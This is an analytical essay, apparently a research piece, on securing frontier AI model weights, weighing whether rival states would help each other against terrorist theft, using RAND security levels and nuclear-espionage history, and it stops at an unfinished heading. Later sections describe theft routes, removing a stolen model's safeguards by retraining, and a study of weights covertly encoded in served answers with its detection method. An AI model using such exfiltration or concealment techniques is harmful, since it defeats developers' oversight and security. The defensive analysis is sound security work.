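# Why security against terrorists also blocks rival states' spies in frontier AI

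## The problem: terrorists and rival states want the same files

Model weights are the numbers that an artificial intelligence (AI) model learns during training, and they hold nearly all of its capabilities. Developers store them as files, and anyone who copies the files can run the model without the developer. Criminals, terrorists, and the intelligence services of rival states all have reason to steal them. The United States and China, the main rivals in AI, spy on each other, but both would be worse off if a terrorist group got hold of a highly capable model.

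Rival states have helped each other secure nuclear material, which neither side meant to steal from the other. Model weights are different because states do want to steal them from their rivals. A government that helped a rival protect weights from terrorists might also keep out its own spies. It is unclear whether governments would refuse to help for that reason.

### What a thief gets

CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* describes weights as billions of numerical parameters that represent a model's knowledge. Training adjusts those numbers repeatedly until the model's outputs come close to what its trainers want. For the largest models, the resulting file runs to terabytes, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND.

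Developers spend heavily to find the right values for a model's weights. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Two years later, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) put the cost of a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. Computing time is only part of the cost, since the weights also embody the developer's data and its improvements in method. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, calls the weights the end product of the whole investment, and a thief gets them without making that investment.

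According to RAND, a thief who has the weights then needs computing power to run the model and knowledge of its architecture, the structure the weights fit into. In 2024 the computing power cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). At that price, the $78 million reportedly spent on training GPT-4 would pay for more than ten trillion words of output. The architecture is far less information than the weights, many employees have to know it, and a thief may be able to work it out from the weights. A file of several terabytes will not run on a laptop, so a small group would have to rent or buy powerful hardware without attracting attention, while a state could use data centres it already has.

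The thief also escapes supervision. A frontier developer (a company or state body that trains the most capable models of its time) normally runs its model on machines it controls, where it can see what customers ask for and cut them off. CBS News reports that in 2026 Anthropic found people using its model Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development, and banned their accounts. A developer can't ban a thief who runs the model on their own hardware, and it can't recall the stolen copy. The thief can also retrain the model until it no longer refuses dangerous requests. Researchers have shown this many times on open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. Bengio and colleagues expect stolen weights to pose similar risks, possibly without any of the precautions that a developer can take before publishing.

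Stealing a model's weights does not give a thief all of the developer's know-how. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a second RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), separates the weights, which give a thief a working model at once, from the techniques that produced them, which would help a thief build the next one. Some of those techniques can be inferred from the weights, but the rest stay with the developer. The stolen model also becomes outdated. At the start of 2026, Bengio and colleagues estimated that the best closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private, led the best open-weight ones by less than a year, so a thief willing to wait that long might have been able to download a comparable model for free.

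### Three kinds of thief

Criminals would steal model weights for money. Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary from the security firm whose chief executive co-wrote the 2024 RAND report, places "opportunistic, financially driven criminals" at the low end of the range of attackers. A gang could use a stolen model without the developer's supervision for fraud, blackmail and computer break-ins, which criminals already attempt with the models on the market. It could also demand a ransom from the developer or sell copies, possibly to a terrorist group or a state. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a thief who lacks the means to use stolen know-how can pass it to someone better equipped. The same is true of stolen weights.

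Terrorists want help in doing harm, and people usually worry most about biological weapons. In 2025 several companies released new models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop such weapons. A group that had the weights could remove those safeguards, and the developer would be unable to notice what the group was doing. It is uncertain how much this would improve the group's chances, because the tests did not establish that the models would help.

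A rival intelligence service would steal a frontier model to help its country catch up or get ahead. The Cipher Brief's 2025 opinion piece *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* describes this motive most fully. It argues that the most valuable targets for China are models that American companies have built but not yet released. Chinese agencies could use them to strengthen military systems and find software flaws for hacking. Chinese developers could use them to speed up their own research, or could distil them, which means training another model on their outputs so that it gains some of the same abilities. That would partly get around American limits on the export of advanced chips. *AI Security Priorities* also warns that a theft by a key adversary could erase years of advantage.

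Both texts argue for stronger security and neither documents a Chinese operation against model weights, so China's motive has to be inferred, though the inference is easy. An American motive to steal Chinese weights is harder to infer, because Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba have published the weights of many of their models. An American intelligence service would have a reason to steal only what Chinese laboratories have not released.

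Around the end of September 2026, Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House of Representatives' select committee on China, wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI about both threats. He warned that a hostile non-state actor with a stolen advanced model could endanger all of humanity, and that China could wipe out the American lead with one click by stealing such a model. Alper's Reuters story, *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, describes the letters.

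### RAND's scales for attackers and defences

Thieves differ in means as well as motive. RAND sorts operations into five grades of operational capacity (OC), based on their people, time, money and prior access. It also defines five security levels (SL), each meant to stop operations of the matching grade, so SL3 should stop OC3 operations.

| Level | Attacker | Defence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | OC1: one person with limited professional skill spends several days and up to $1,000, with no prior infrastructure or access. | SL1: the system likely stops amateurs, along with better hackers who attack at random. |
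| 2 | OC2: one capable professional spends several weeks and up to $10,000, with personal attack tools already in place. | SL2: the system likely stops most professionals who are looking for an easy target. |
| 3 | OC3: ten experienced professionals spend several months and up to $1 million, or an insider abuses the access that comes with the job. | SL3: the system likely stops crime syndicates, well-resourced terrorist groups, industrial spies and insiders. |
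| 4 | OC4: a hundred specialists spend a year and up to $10 million, with a state's infrastructure and legal cover behind them. | SL4: the system likely stops most standard operations by leading state services. |
| 5 | OC5: a thousand specialists, years ahead of public knowledge, spend years and up to $1 billion on one operation. | SL5: its owner could plausibly claim that the system stops most top-priority operations by the most capable states. |

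Terrorists, organised criminals and disgruntled employees share the third grade because robust defence against any of them takes a similar investment. State services start at the fourth, OC4, and RAND estimates that the top cyber powers can each run more than a hundred OC4 operations a year. Each grade includes the abilities of the grades below it, so a system that stops a state's standard operation should also stop a terrorist group. The definitions do not establish how much a system built to SL3 would hamper a state.

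### What thieves have taken so far

Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. Nine months later, Alper wrote that few such thefts were known but named none. Khanna's letters asked the companies for data on every known attempt by China or other hostile actors to access their weights.

RAND's 2024 report mentions at least one case, "and arguably two", in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, and it cites news stories about Meta in 2023 and the French developer Mistral in 2024. In both cases, the company had already shared the model with outsiders, and someone passed on a copy without permission. The damage is as permanent as after a theft, but such a leak is little evidence of whether anyone can break into the place where a developer keeps an unreleased model.

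Distillation is also different from stealing a model's files. A joint report from the House Committee on Homeland Security (2026) alleges that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models, and OpenAI and Anthropic have accused Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Moonshot, of distilling theirs. RAND lists distillation among its 38 routes of attack. But a company that distils a model collects answers from it, as a customer does, and uses them to build an imitation. It never takes the original file, so better security around that file would not prevent this.

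The absence of a confirmed theft offers some reassurance about criminals but very little about states. A gang that wants to sell copies has to tell buyers it has them, and the news tends to spread. An intelligence service that had copied a rival's best model would have every reason to keep quiet. Many of the national security experts RAND consulted said that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public, and most advanced intrusions last for years before anyone discovers them.

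### The argument in four steps

The case against cooperation runs as follows. "Hardening" means making a system more difficult to break into or steal from.

1. Defences that keep non-state thieves away from model weights also stop the intelligence services of rival states.
2. Rival states want each other's weights.
3. So a state that helps its rival to harden imposes a cost on its own intelligence service.
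4. States will not pay that cost, and therefore will not help.

Step 1 depends partly on engineering. Some defences may stop ten criminals but barely slow a thousand spies, so the helper would give up little by sharing them. Nuclear material differs at step 2. That step may also hold more strongly for one side than for the other, as the Chinese habit of publishing weights suggests.

Step 3 follows from the first two only if the helper's spies had some prospect of getting in and the rival was unlikely to build the same defences unaided. If Chinese laboratories were going to reach SL3 next year anyway, American advice that gets them there this year deprives American intelligence of one year of easier access. Step 4 is a prediction about behaviour, which can be tested only against the record of what states have done in comparable positions. A government could accept the loss in step 3 and still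 help if it feared a terrorist with a stolen model more than it valued the chance to steal one.

### Copying a model and watching a rival

The downside in step 3 also depends on the spies' aim. They may want to copy the rival's models and use them (acquisition), or to find out what the rival has and what it intends to do with it (monitoring). The Cipher Brief touches on monitoring when it warns that Chinese hackers could end up knowing more about unreleased American models than American national security officials do. That would be a serious intelligence success even if the hackers copied no weights.

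Hardening may do more to prevent the theft of a model's weights than the theft of information about the model, because the weights are a much larger file. RAND's SL4 includes a limit, built into the hardware, on how fast data can leave the system that holds the weights. If the limit were one megabyte per second, copying out a one-terabyte file would take more than eleven days, and the defenders would have that long to notice. A two-page memo on what the model can do would get out in a fraction of a second, and it would probably be in somebody's email, where the limit doesn't apply. When an intruder got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023, the breach exposed details of how the company designs its AI systems, which are useful to anyone trying to follow its progress.

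Brass-Gershovich and colleagues draw the same contrast for technical know-how, which lies between the two aims because a rival can use it to build models but it leaks through the routes used for monitoring. A developer can gather weights on a few guarded servers, while know-how is spread over code, documents, conversations and people's memories, and a spy can pick it up from a screen or at a party. Protecting it takes further measures on top of those for the weights, and according to the report, a developer might reasonably protect its weights at level 4 and its know-how at level 2.

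Security against acquiring the weights overlaps with security against monitoring, though. SL3 already calls for a programme to detect disloyal staff, and an employee whom a foreign service pays to describe a laboratory's plans is the kind of person it is meant to catch. Vetting staff and sweeping offices for hidden devices would hinder monitoring as much as acquisition. A state that wanted to help its rival with security and still follow the rival's progress would therefore do best to help protect only the machines that store and run the weights, not staff or office networks.

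## Fissile material, bomb designs and model weights

In the later Cold War, rival states did not want to steal each other's finished nuclear warheads. But the Soviet Union worked hard to steal warhead designs, and rival states wanted to steal each other's uranium while it was scarce.

A nuclear bomb needs fissile material, which is uranium or plutonium that can sustain an explosive chain reaction. It also needs a design, which is information about how to make that material explode. Model weights are information too, but a thief can use them almost at once, like a finished bomb.

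### Why the superpowers did not need each other's warheads

By the mid-1980s the world had about 70,000 nuclear weapons, some 40,000 of them Soviet, according to the Stanford historian David Holloway (*David Holloway’s Interview*, National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, 2018). Stealing one American warhead would have given a terrorist group its first bomb but enlarged the Soviet arsenal by only 0.0025 per cent, and a Soviet attempt might have started a war. Either superpower could therefore help the other guard its stockpile while giving up almost nothing.

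A spy agency might still have wanted a warhead to take apart so it could learn the design. States want designs even when they already have bombs of their own. In 1999 the Cox Report, by a committee of the US House of Representatives, accused China of stealing American warhead designs.

The superpowers were indifferent to each other's material partly because each had plenty of its own. In August 1945 the Soviet Union did not yet know where it would get uranium for a bomb. That spring, Soviet scientists in occupied Germany had found a hundred tons of uranium oxide hidden in Neustadt. Igor Kurchatov, who led the Soviet bomb project, reckoned this find saved a year on the first experimental reactor. American troops removed a thousand tons from an area about to pass to Soviet control. Once the Soviet government made uranium a priority, Holloway says, it eventually found as much as it needed.

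Already having plenty may not reduce a state's motive to steal AI models the way it does with nuclear weapons. A warhead built in 1985 could still destroy a city in 1990, but a frontier model can fall behind within a year, which gives the state with the weaker model a reason to steal again.

### Material, designs and weights compared

| Property | Fissile material | Weapon design | Model weights |
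|---|---|---|---|
| Does the theft deprive the owner? | Yes, the owner has less left. | No, the owner keeps the original and loses only the secret. | No, the owner can go on running the model. |
| Would stock-taking reveal the theft? | Yes, if the owner knew how much there was. | No. | No, though the copying may leave traces. |
| Does it work without an industrial base? | Partly. The thief still has to build a weapon but can skip the hardest stage. | No, the thief has to produce fissile material. | Yes, if the thief can get enough computing power. |
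| What does it add for a state that has its own? | Almost nothing, once the state has a large stock. | The rival's improvements, which may save years of work. | The rival's lead, until the model is out of date. |

The Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme to build the bomb, shows that an owner may not notice the theft of information. Its security staff listened to telephone calls and read letters at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb. They did not catch a single spy there, according to *Why spy?* (Wellerstein, 2015). An inventory would not have revealed the theft either, because nothing would have been missing. The most important spy at Los Alamos, the physicist Klaus Fuchs, confessed in January 1950, five months after the Soviet Union tested its own bomb.

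Weights are slightly easier to protect than a blueprint because such a large file is harder to copy unnoticed. RAND also points out that most people who use a model never need to read the weights, so a developer can let staff work through an interface that resists copying. But copying leaves the original file in place, so someone has to notice the theft while it is happening or find traces of it in the logs, whereas a guard who misses the theft of a canister of plutonium can still discover the loss at the next count.

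### What Klaus Fuchs passed on

Fuchs was a communist who had fled Nazi Germany and joined British atomic research. He offered his services to Soviet intelligence in late 1941 and reached Los Alamos in 1944. From there he sent Moscow a detailed description of the plutonium bomb that the United States dropped on Nagasaki. He also reported on spontaneous fission in plutonium, the tendency of some atoms to split unprompted, which can set off a bomb too early. Soviet physicists had no plutonium, so they could not have measured this themselves. Theodore Hall, a 19-year-old physicist at the same laboratory, separately supplied information on the design that helped confirm what Fuchs had sent.

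Kurchatov and his chief designer, Yulii Khariton, were under pressure to work quickly, so they copied the American design. The US Department of Energy's history *Espionage and the Manhattan Project* calls the device they tested in August 1949 "virtually identical" to the first American one. It estimates that espionage probably sped up the Soviet bomb by at least 12 to 18 months. The Federation of American Scientists mentions estimates of about two years. Wellerstein thinks the time saved is hard to quantify, because Soviet scientists did not entirely trust the stolen information and redid all the work independently.

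Even two years is a modest gain from spies who had delivered the design of a working bomb. Moscow had that design in 1945 but needed four more years to build a bomb, because most of the work lies in producing the fissile material, and the design did not help with that. By 1951 more than 600,000 people worked on the Soviet programme, about half of them mining or prospecting for uranium. Engineers had to close the first plutonium reactor for a year, and the enrichment plants delivered no highly enriched uranium until 1951.

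Stolen information may help even less when the thief's own scientists are nearly as advanced as the victim's. In 1948 Fuchs passed on American ideas for a hydrogen bomb. The Soviet leadership set up two groups to work on one and showed the intelligence to only one group. Andrei Sakharov, who worked in the other group, devised the design that the Soviet Union tested in August 1953, and Holloway knows of no evidence that the intelligence helped him. This is a single case, and Fuchs sent an untested concept from 1946, whereas stolen model weights already work.

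### How Khan's blueprints reached Iran and Libya

The Pakistani metallurgist A. Q. Khan stole information about producing fissile material, the stage that had held up the Soviet Union. In 1972 he took a job with a subcontractor of the Dutch partner in Urenco, a European consortium that enriches uranium. Its centrifuges spin uranium gas at high speed to separate out the kind a bomb needs. Laufer (2005), in *A. Q. Khan Nuclear Chronology*, records that Khan was visiting the enrichment plant within a week, without official clearance but with his employers' consent. In late 1974 they gave him advanced German centrifuge designs to translate, and he had 16 days of unsupervised access to them. A year later he left for Pakistan with copied blueprints and the contact details of nearly 100 suppliers.

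Pakistan enriched its first uranium in April 1978 and had enough for a weapon by the mid-1980s. Dutch prosecutors won an espionage conviction against Khan in 1983 but lost it on appeal two years later. They did not try again, partly because they could not obtain any of the documents he had taken.

American intelligence officials had twice persuaded the Dutch authorities not to arrest Khan, putting the chance to keep watching him ahead of security. But Western services apparently missed a crucial change in the mid-1980s, when Khan reportedly began ordering twice as many components as Pakistan needed so that he could sell the rest.

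Khan's first customer was Iran. In 1987 Iranian officials paid about $3 million for a set of designs in a Dubai hotel room, according to openDemocracy. The New World's *The father of Iran’s nuclear programme* adds that the price included a starter kit of components. The CIA knew of the sale by 1989, but its analysts thought it was an isolated deal or had produced nothing. Iran did struggle to build centrifuges from the designs, and in 1993 it returned to Khan for machines and parts, which became the foundation of its enrichment programme.

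Libya bought on a larger scale. It received 20 assembled centrifuges in 1997 and ordered components for 10,000 more in 2000, roughly a million parts. In late 2001 or early 2002 it received blueprints for a bomb, with Chinese notes in the margins. Khan had acquired the design of a bomb that China tested in 1966, and a Chinese design had apparently reached Libya through Pakistan. The Council on Foreign Relations describes Libya's purchases as nearly "turn-key". Libya still had no bomb when it renounced its programme in December 2003, two months after centrifuge parts bound for Libya were seized from a German ship, the BBC China.

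Iran and Libya got Urenco's designs from Khan, so neither had to break into Urenco. Once Khan had the designs, keeping them secure depended on him. An intelligence service that copied a rival's model weights would create the same problem, because its copy could leak through corrupt officials or a break-in. A government that values its spies' access to a rival's weights should set that benefit against the risk that terrorists obtain the copy.

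Khan's known customers were all states, perhaps because few others could have used a centrifuge. Stolen weights would have a wider market.

### Weights as a design that already works

Someone who bought stolen weights would avoid most of the trouble Iran had with its drawings, because they would have nothing to manufacture. They would need computing power to run the model, roughly as a bomb design needs fissile material, but unlike highly enriched uranium, computing power can be rented from companies by the hour.

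How much computing power a thief has still matters. A small group with a few rented machines could query a stolen model, which might be enough to plan an attack. A state with its own data centres could run thousands of copies at once for research or hacking. The stolen weights are therefore worth more to the state, though the small group may be more dangerous.

Weights are also easier to check than most stolen secrets. In October 1941 a Soviet agent in London obtained a British report concluding that a bomb could be made with 25 pounds of highly enriched uranium. The report reached Lavrentiy Beria, Stalin's chief of police and intelligence, who apparently suspected disinformation. The Soviet government, with the German army approaching Moscow, did nothing with it. A thief with doubts about a stolen model could run it and compare its answers with the public version's. This would quickly show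 whether the model was any good, though it would not rule out a hidden flaw.

### Know-how is harder to contain than weights

Wellerstein describes a dispute in the late 1940s over what secrets about the atomic bomb were left to protect. Some scientists argued that the only secret had been that a bomb could work, and that the bombing of Hiroshima had revealed it. Generals such as Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, replied that building a bomb also required countless practical techniques. They argued that a rival would need time and money to rediscover these, and that the delay alone made secrecy worthwhile.

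AI developers have technical know-how to protect too, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call algorithmic insights. Their report for RAND extends the five security levels for weights to this kind of knowledge. For the report, 20 experts rated how feasible various attacks are and how well defences would work. The framework lists 44 routes of attack and describes the protection needed at each level. It is based more on expert judgement than on measured break-ins, so its levels are best read as informed estimates.

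RAND's second security level for weights already requires a developer to keep them on servers and off laptops, which blocks many ways of stealing them. Know-how is too widely spread for a similar rule to work. Experts rated recruiting or deceiving staff as highly feasible for every category of attacker, including amateurs.

Even the most valuable insights can be short. The attention mechanism of the transformer, the architecture behind modern language models, is simple enough to leak in an overheard phone call. Someone else may also reach the same idea independently. In 1941 two Soviet physicists calculated that a bomb would need about 10 kilograms of uranium, starting from a paper that Rudolf Peierls, a physicist in Britain, had published openly.

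Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend dividing knowledge into compartments, so that few people know all of it. At level 4, encryption separates the compartments, and a spy who gets a job at the company can reach only one of them. At level 5, researchers work on the most sensitive insights only at approved sites cut off from outside networks. Their travel is restricted, and they may live on site. The experts largely agreed that such measures would be costly but disagreed about whether the protection was worth it.

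Insights can be worth more to a state than any single model. Between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, and a technique can go on improving models for generations. But using a technique usually takes chips, data and engineers that a terrorist group would lack. Some methods for improving a finished model are exceptions, because a small team can afford to apply them to a model that anyone can download. Both terrorists and a rival state's spies can use weights, but the spies generally have far more use for insights. A state that wanted to help its rival keep AI from terrorists could therefore leave most of the know-how out of that help.

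### Which parts of the nuclear analogy survive

Rival states share an interest in keeping terrorists from getting frontier AI, as they do with nuclear weapons. In both cases they need to prevent theft, because a government that loses a bomb design or a set of model weights has little hope of recovering every copy.

Nuclear security also has a second line of defence, which only partly carries over to AI. Libya had a bomb design but still needed a million centrifuge parts from abroad, and a ship carrying some of them could be stopped. Advanced chips are physical objects too, and governments can restrict their sale, which could limit how many copies of a stolen model a thief runs. Such restrictions would do much less against a group that rents a few machines in a data centre alongside thousands of legitimate customers.

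The analogy fails because a state that helps a rival guard its weights also shuts out its own spies. Nuclear powers could help each other guard warheads and plutonium because their spies were after other things. Helping a rival guard its weights is closer to the Soviet Union advising on security at Los Alamos in 1944. Good advice would have kept Moscow from getting the design that Fuchs sent, and so delayed its bomb by perhaps one or two years. Moscow would still have got the bomb, since Holloway believes Soviet physicists could have built one without the spies, though more slowly. A state with capable AI developers of its own would likewise lose time if it shut out its spies, with the delay depending on how far behind its rival it was. A state without such developers might lose its only way to get a comparable model, unless it could use distillation or wait for someone to publish one.

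## How far defences against criminals also stop a state

Step 1 of the argument against cooperation is that defences that stop criminals also stop a rival state's spies. This claim is only partly true if a laboratory can protect its model weights from criminals but not from a state.

### Eight routes open only to states

RAND's 2024 report estimates what each grade of attacker can do. RAND interviewed 32 people for the report, including 14 senior staff of frontier AI companies and six government specialists in information security. The report lists 38 ways to get at a model's weights, ranging from out-of-date software and stolen passwords to bribery and military takeover. RAND included a method if it found a real case, if most of the experts who commented thought the method likely to emerge, or if several of them vouched for cases that had never become public.

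The experts then scored each route for each grade of attacker, from 1 (low feasibility) to 5 (high). A score estimates how likely a single attack is to succeed against an average technology company with only basic security. An attack succeeds if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, and reaching them may take several attacks in a row. A high score therefore doesn't mean that the attacker would get into a well-defended laboratory.

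Eight of the 38 routes scored 1 for OC1 to OC3, the grades that include amateurs, criminals, terrorists and insiders, but more than 1 for OC4 or OC5. A state can use these eight as well as every route that a criminal can, so a developer that blocked everything criminals can do would still have to defend against the eight.

The number is less certain than it looks. Most experts commented on only a minority of the routes, and RAND describes the published scores as a rough centre of their opinions. The experts agreed far more about amateurs and criminals than about states. States have kept new methods hidden for years or decades in the past, and RAND assumes that some are still unknown to security experts, so the true number may well be higher.

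### Using the same route with better tools

A state may also be much better than criminals at using the same route, which a count of routes doesn't show. Both may break in through a zero-day, a software flaw unknown to the software's maker, but a criminal group might have one while a leading state can draw on many. RAND's benchmark for SL3 has two independent layers of security, so a thief who gets through one still faces another. Because a state may have enough zero-days to get through two layers, RAND recommends four for SL4 and eight for SL5.

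Better security also makes spying take up more of a state's limited resources. A state has usually paid for its tools already, so reusing them costs little, but each use risks exposing a flaw that its spies wanted to keep for other targets. Even the leading cyber powers can run only a handful of OC5 operations, so an agency that wanted the weights from a laboratory at SL4 would have to make that laboratory one of its top priorities. It might well do so for a rival's best model, but perhaps not for the second-best.

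The experts disagreed about how well these defences would stop a state. Some thought the SL3 measures were enough to keep out every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. Helping a rival reach SL3 would shut out the helper's own spies entirely if the optimists are right, but would leave the helper's most important operations unaffected if the pessimists are. RAND's own levels lie between these views, and neither side has much evidence because there is no confirmed theft to study.

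### Which measures stop which thieves

RAND generally placed each security measure at the lowest level whose attackers make it necessary, so readers can separate the measures a developer needs against any serious thief from those it needs only against states.

| Area | Needed against any serious thief (up to SL3) | Needed only against states (SL4 and SL5) |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Install updates very quickly, and keep the code that handles the weights small and simple. | Employ people who can find zero-days before an attacker does. |
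| Networks | Keep the weights on dedicated machines with tightly controlled access. | Isolate the weights, at SL5 on a network with no outside connection. |
| Hardware | Consider security when choosing suppliers. | Audit the code inside devices, and at SL5 buy only from extremely reliable sources or build in-house. |
| Buildings | Guard or lock data centres, and sweep them for intruders and hidden devices. | Protect equipment against eavesdropping on the signals it gives off. |
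| People | Look for disloyal staff, and make sensitive access depend on several people's approval. | Test employees' integrity from time to time, and vet investors. |
| Independent layers | Two. | Four at SL4 and eight at SL5. |

The measures against states would also stop criminals, but a developer worried only about criminals has no reason to pay for them. Measures against criminals also hinder states. RAND notes that the SL3 precautions against disloyal employees hinder outsiders who pose as employees or take over their devices, and a foreign intelligence service might do either. Each level includes the measures in the levels below it, so a rival that reached SL3 with outside help would already meet some of the requirements for SL4.

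A government that wanted to stop terrorists but keep its own access could share the measures up to SL3 and withhold the rest. Its spies would then lose only their easy operations.

### Anthropic's line between criminals and states

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) drew a similar line. It required AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) security, which meant strong protection against non-state thieves, for models that could significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree to make or obtain a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It left protection against states to ASL-4, which Anthropic had yet to specify. Anthropic first applied ASL-3 to its model Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed that level of security.

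ASL-3 covered terrorists, organised crime and state programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques. Anthropic excluded state programmes that target the company specifically, for instance by developing a new attack method or compromising an insider. It also excluded about ten non-state groups that have state-level resources or backing and can build new attacks using zero-days.

Anthropic widened the exclusions in May 2025 to cover all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised insiders, according to its policy page (Anthropic, 2026). Until then it had excluded only insiders who were both sophisticated and state-compromised. Anthropic explains the change in the change log of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The weapons danger that ASL-3 addresses comes from large numbers of people using an unguarded model. Anthropic thought this was more likely to result from a trick that defeats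 the model's refusals than from theft, and that few employees could steal the weights anyway.

That reasoning is weaker if a single terrorist group with a bribed employee could cause a catastrophe. It also makes ASL-3 narrower than RAND's SL3, which covers insiders. A foreign service that recruits an employee might therefore find it easier to steal from a laboratory at ASL-3 than from one at SL3.

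The version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy in force since July 2026 no longer lists the attackers that ASL-3 should stop. Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections. It also recommends that all developers guard against opportunistic theft of models that could help novices make known chemical or biological weapons. For models that could replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons of these kinds, or that could fully automate AI research, it recommends security roughly in line with RAND's SL4. Anthropic does not commit to following these recommendations unilaterally.

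Anthropic also suggests that actors bound by a credible safety regime could stop treating one another as threats to their weights. Presumably it matters less who holds a dangerous model if every holder follows the same safety rules. But the regime would not remove the commercial or military reasons for theft. And if its members still needed SL4 against states outside it, those defences would also keep out one another's spies.

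Other developers' security is harder to assess. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the published policies of twelve companies on 65 criteria. Anthropic came first with 34 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent. Many commitments were too vague to show what a company would do. The scores measure written promises, and a company may protect its weights better or worse than it promises.

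In the conference talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025) estimated that most frontier laboratories were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, while a few might have begun work on SL4 and some were far behind. Her estimate was informal, based on her dealings with the companies, and is now more than a year old. If it was roughly right, most laboratories in 2025 could not yet keep out organised criminals, and a state would have had little need for its eight additional routes.

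### What it would take to stop a top-priority operation

Thiergart co-led the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025 whose members include security engineers from frontier laboratories. A year later the group released the first draft of *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), which describes what a laboratory would need to defend against the top-priority operations of the most capable states. Thiergart and colleagues want laboratories to have the option of reaching SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to be able to activate it within six months of deciding to. The draft concentrates on buildings, chips and other things that take years to prepare.

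The weights would sit in enclaves, each inside a single building, on a network with no outside connection. An enclave would run only code that the laboratory had tested and signed. The buildings would follow parts of the American standard for rooms that hold secret intelligence, with shielding against stray signals and entrances that stop an intruder from slipping in behind an employee. Staff would be divided into five tiers by access. Vetting for the top two would include interviews with the employees and their referees. Only people in the highest tier could enter the most sensitive areas without an escort, and even they could not go in alone.

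In 2024 RAND judged that existing products and standard methods could not defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state. A developer worried only about criminals would be unlikely to isolate its model from the internet, partly because most customers reach models that way and isolation makes them so difficult to use. Thiergart and colleagues therefore design mainly for a laboratory close to automating AI research, where the model may earn more from in-house research than from serving customers. Even there, training a model across several sites might become impractical, because staff would have to carry large transfers between enclaves on encrypted physical media.

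Companies may not be able to reach SL5 by themselves. Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether companies can vet staff well enough without a government's help. They add that current AI chips fall short of the standard, and that the protection in commercial chips is not designed to withstand physical attack. A rival government could hardly help with these problems, since no laboratory would let a foreign intelligence service vet its staff. A laboratory might reach SL3 with advice from abroad, but it would need its own government's help to reach SL5.

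Governments can also threaten to retaliate against other states, though such threats would do little against a terrorist group that has no territory or economy to lose. *AI Security Priorities*, whose rankings drew on more than 20 industry leaders, officials and experts, ranks a national strategy for deterring theft and sabotage by states first in importance. Irregular, which sells security services to AI laboratories, helped design the method, but its disclosure does not list deterrence among the recommendations that match its business.

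### Slowing the weights down

Limits on outgoing data apply equally to every thief, because the time it takes to copy out a model is its size divided by the rate at which data can leave. Two terabytes take about 33 minutes at one gigabyte per second and about 231 days at 100 kilobytes per second.

An OC3 operation lasts only months, so a transfer limit of 100 kilobytes per second would probably make the theft take too long for it. A state that can wait a year or more could still finish. To make the theft last more than a year, the limit would have to be below about 63 kilobytes per second.

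A long wait also makes the stolen model less valuable to a state, because its rival may have built a better one in the meantime. Terrorists who want help with a weapon need only a model that is good enough, so they would still get nearly everything they wanted if they could stay hidden for 231 days. The limit therefore hurts a state that wants to catch up even if its spies are patient enough to beat it, because the model they steal might no longer be worth having.

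A system limited to 100 kilobytes per second can still send out roughly 17,000 words of plain text every second, which is plenty for a team of researchers but far too little for a large public service. The limit would allow less than nine gigabytes a day, and companies that serve models to customers often send and receive hundreds.

RAND's experts disagreed heatedly about such limits. Some thought them extremely useful and only a minor inconvenience, while others thought they would fail to stop theft and severely harm legitimate use. Which view is right probably depends on whether the machines serve customers. Thiergart and colleagues propose placing a physical limit around each enclave, so that the weights stay inside even if every other defence fails.

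### Weights hidden in ordinary answers

A company that serves a model to customers has to send out a lot of data, and a thief could hide the model's weights in it. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) considers an attacker who has taken control of a machine that answers customers' questions. The attacker slightly alters the wording of the answers to encode pieces of the weights. The answers still look like normal text, so a filter that looks for long strings of numbers or odd phrasing would miss them.

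The proposed defence depends on how a language model writes. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software picks one at random. A starting number called a seed determines the random choices, so anyone who has the model, the seed and the customer's question can repeat the calculation and see which token the model should have produced. Rinberg and colleagues would have a separate, trusted machine do this and flag answers that differ too much. Checking an answer also takes less computing time than writing it, because the machine can process the finished text all at once instead of producing it token by token.

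Even on an uncompromised machine, small rounding differences between runs can change which token the model produces. The researchers therefore estimate how likely each token is, given the variation they expect from such a machine. An attacker can still hide information within that variation, but much less of it.

They tested the method on four open-weight models with 3 billion to 30 billion parameters. On the largest, the method limited an attacker who wanted to avoid detection to hiding stolen information in less than 0.5 per cent of the outgoing data, with a false-alarm rate below 1 per cent. Stealing a one-terabyte model from a service that sends out about a terabyte a day would then take more than 200 days instead of about one. The two-terabyte model from the earlier example would take more than 400.

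These figures come from models much smaller than a frontier developer's best. The method also fails if the attacker controls the checking machine, and it doesn't cover other routes out of the building. Rinberg and colleagues present it mainly as a step from SL3 towards SL4. It would also catch software faults that make a model give wrong answers, so a developer might install it for reasons unrelated to spies. A government that recommended it to a rival could therefore be giving the rival something it was about to adopt anyway.

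### Whether criminals are catching up

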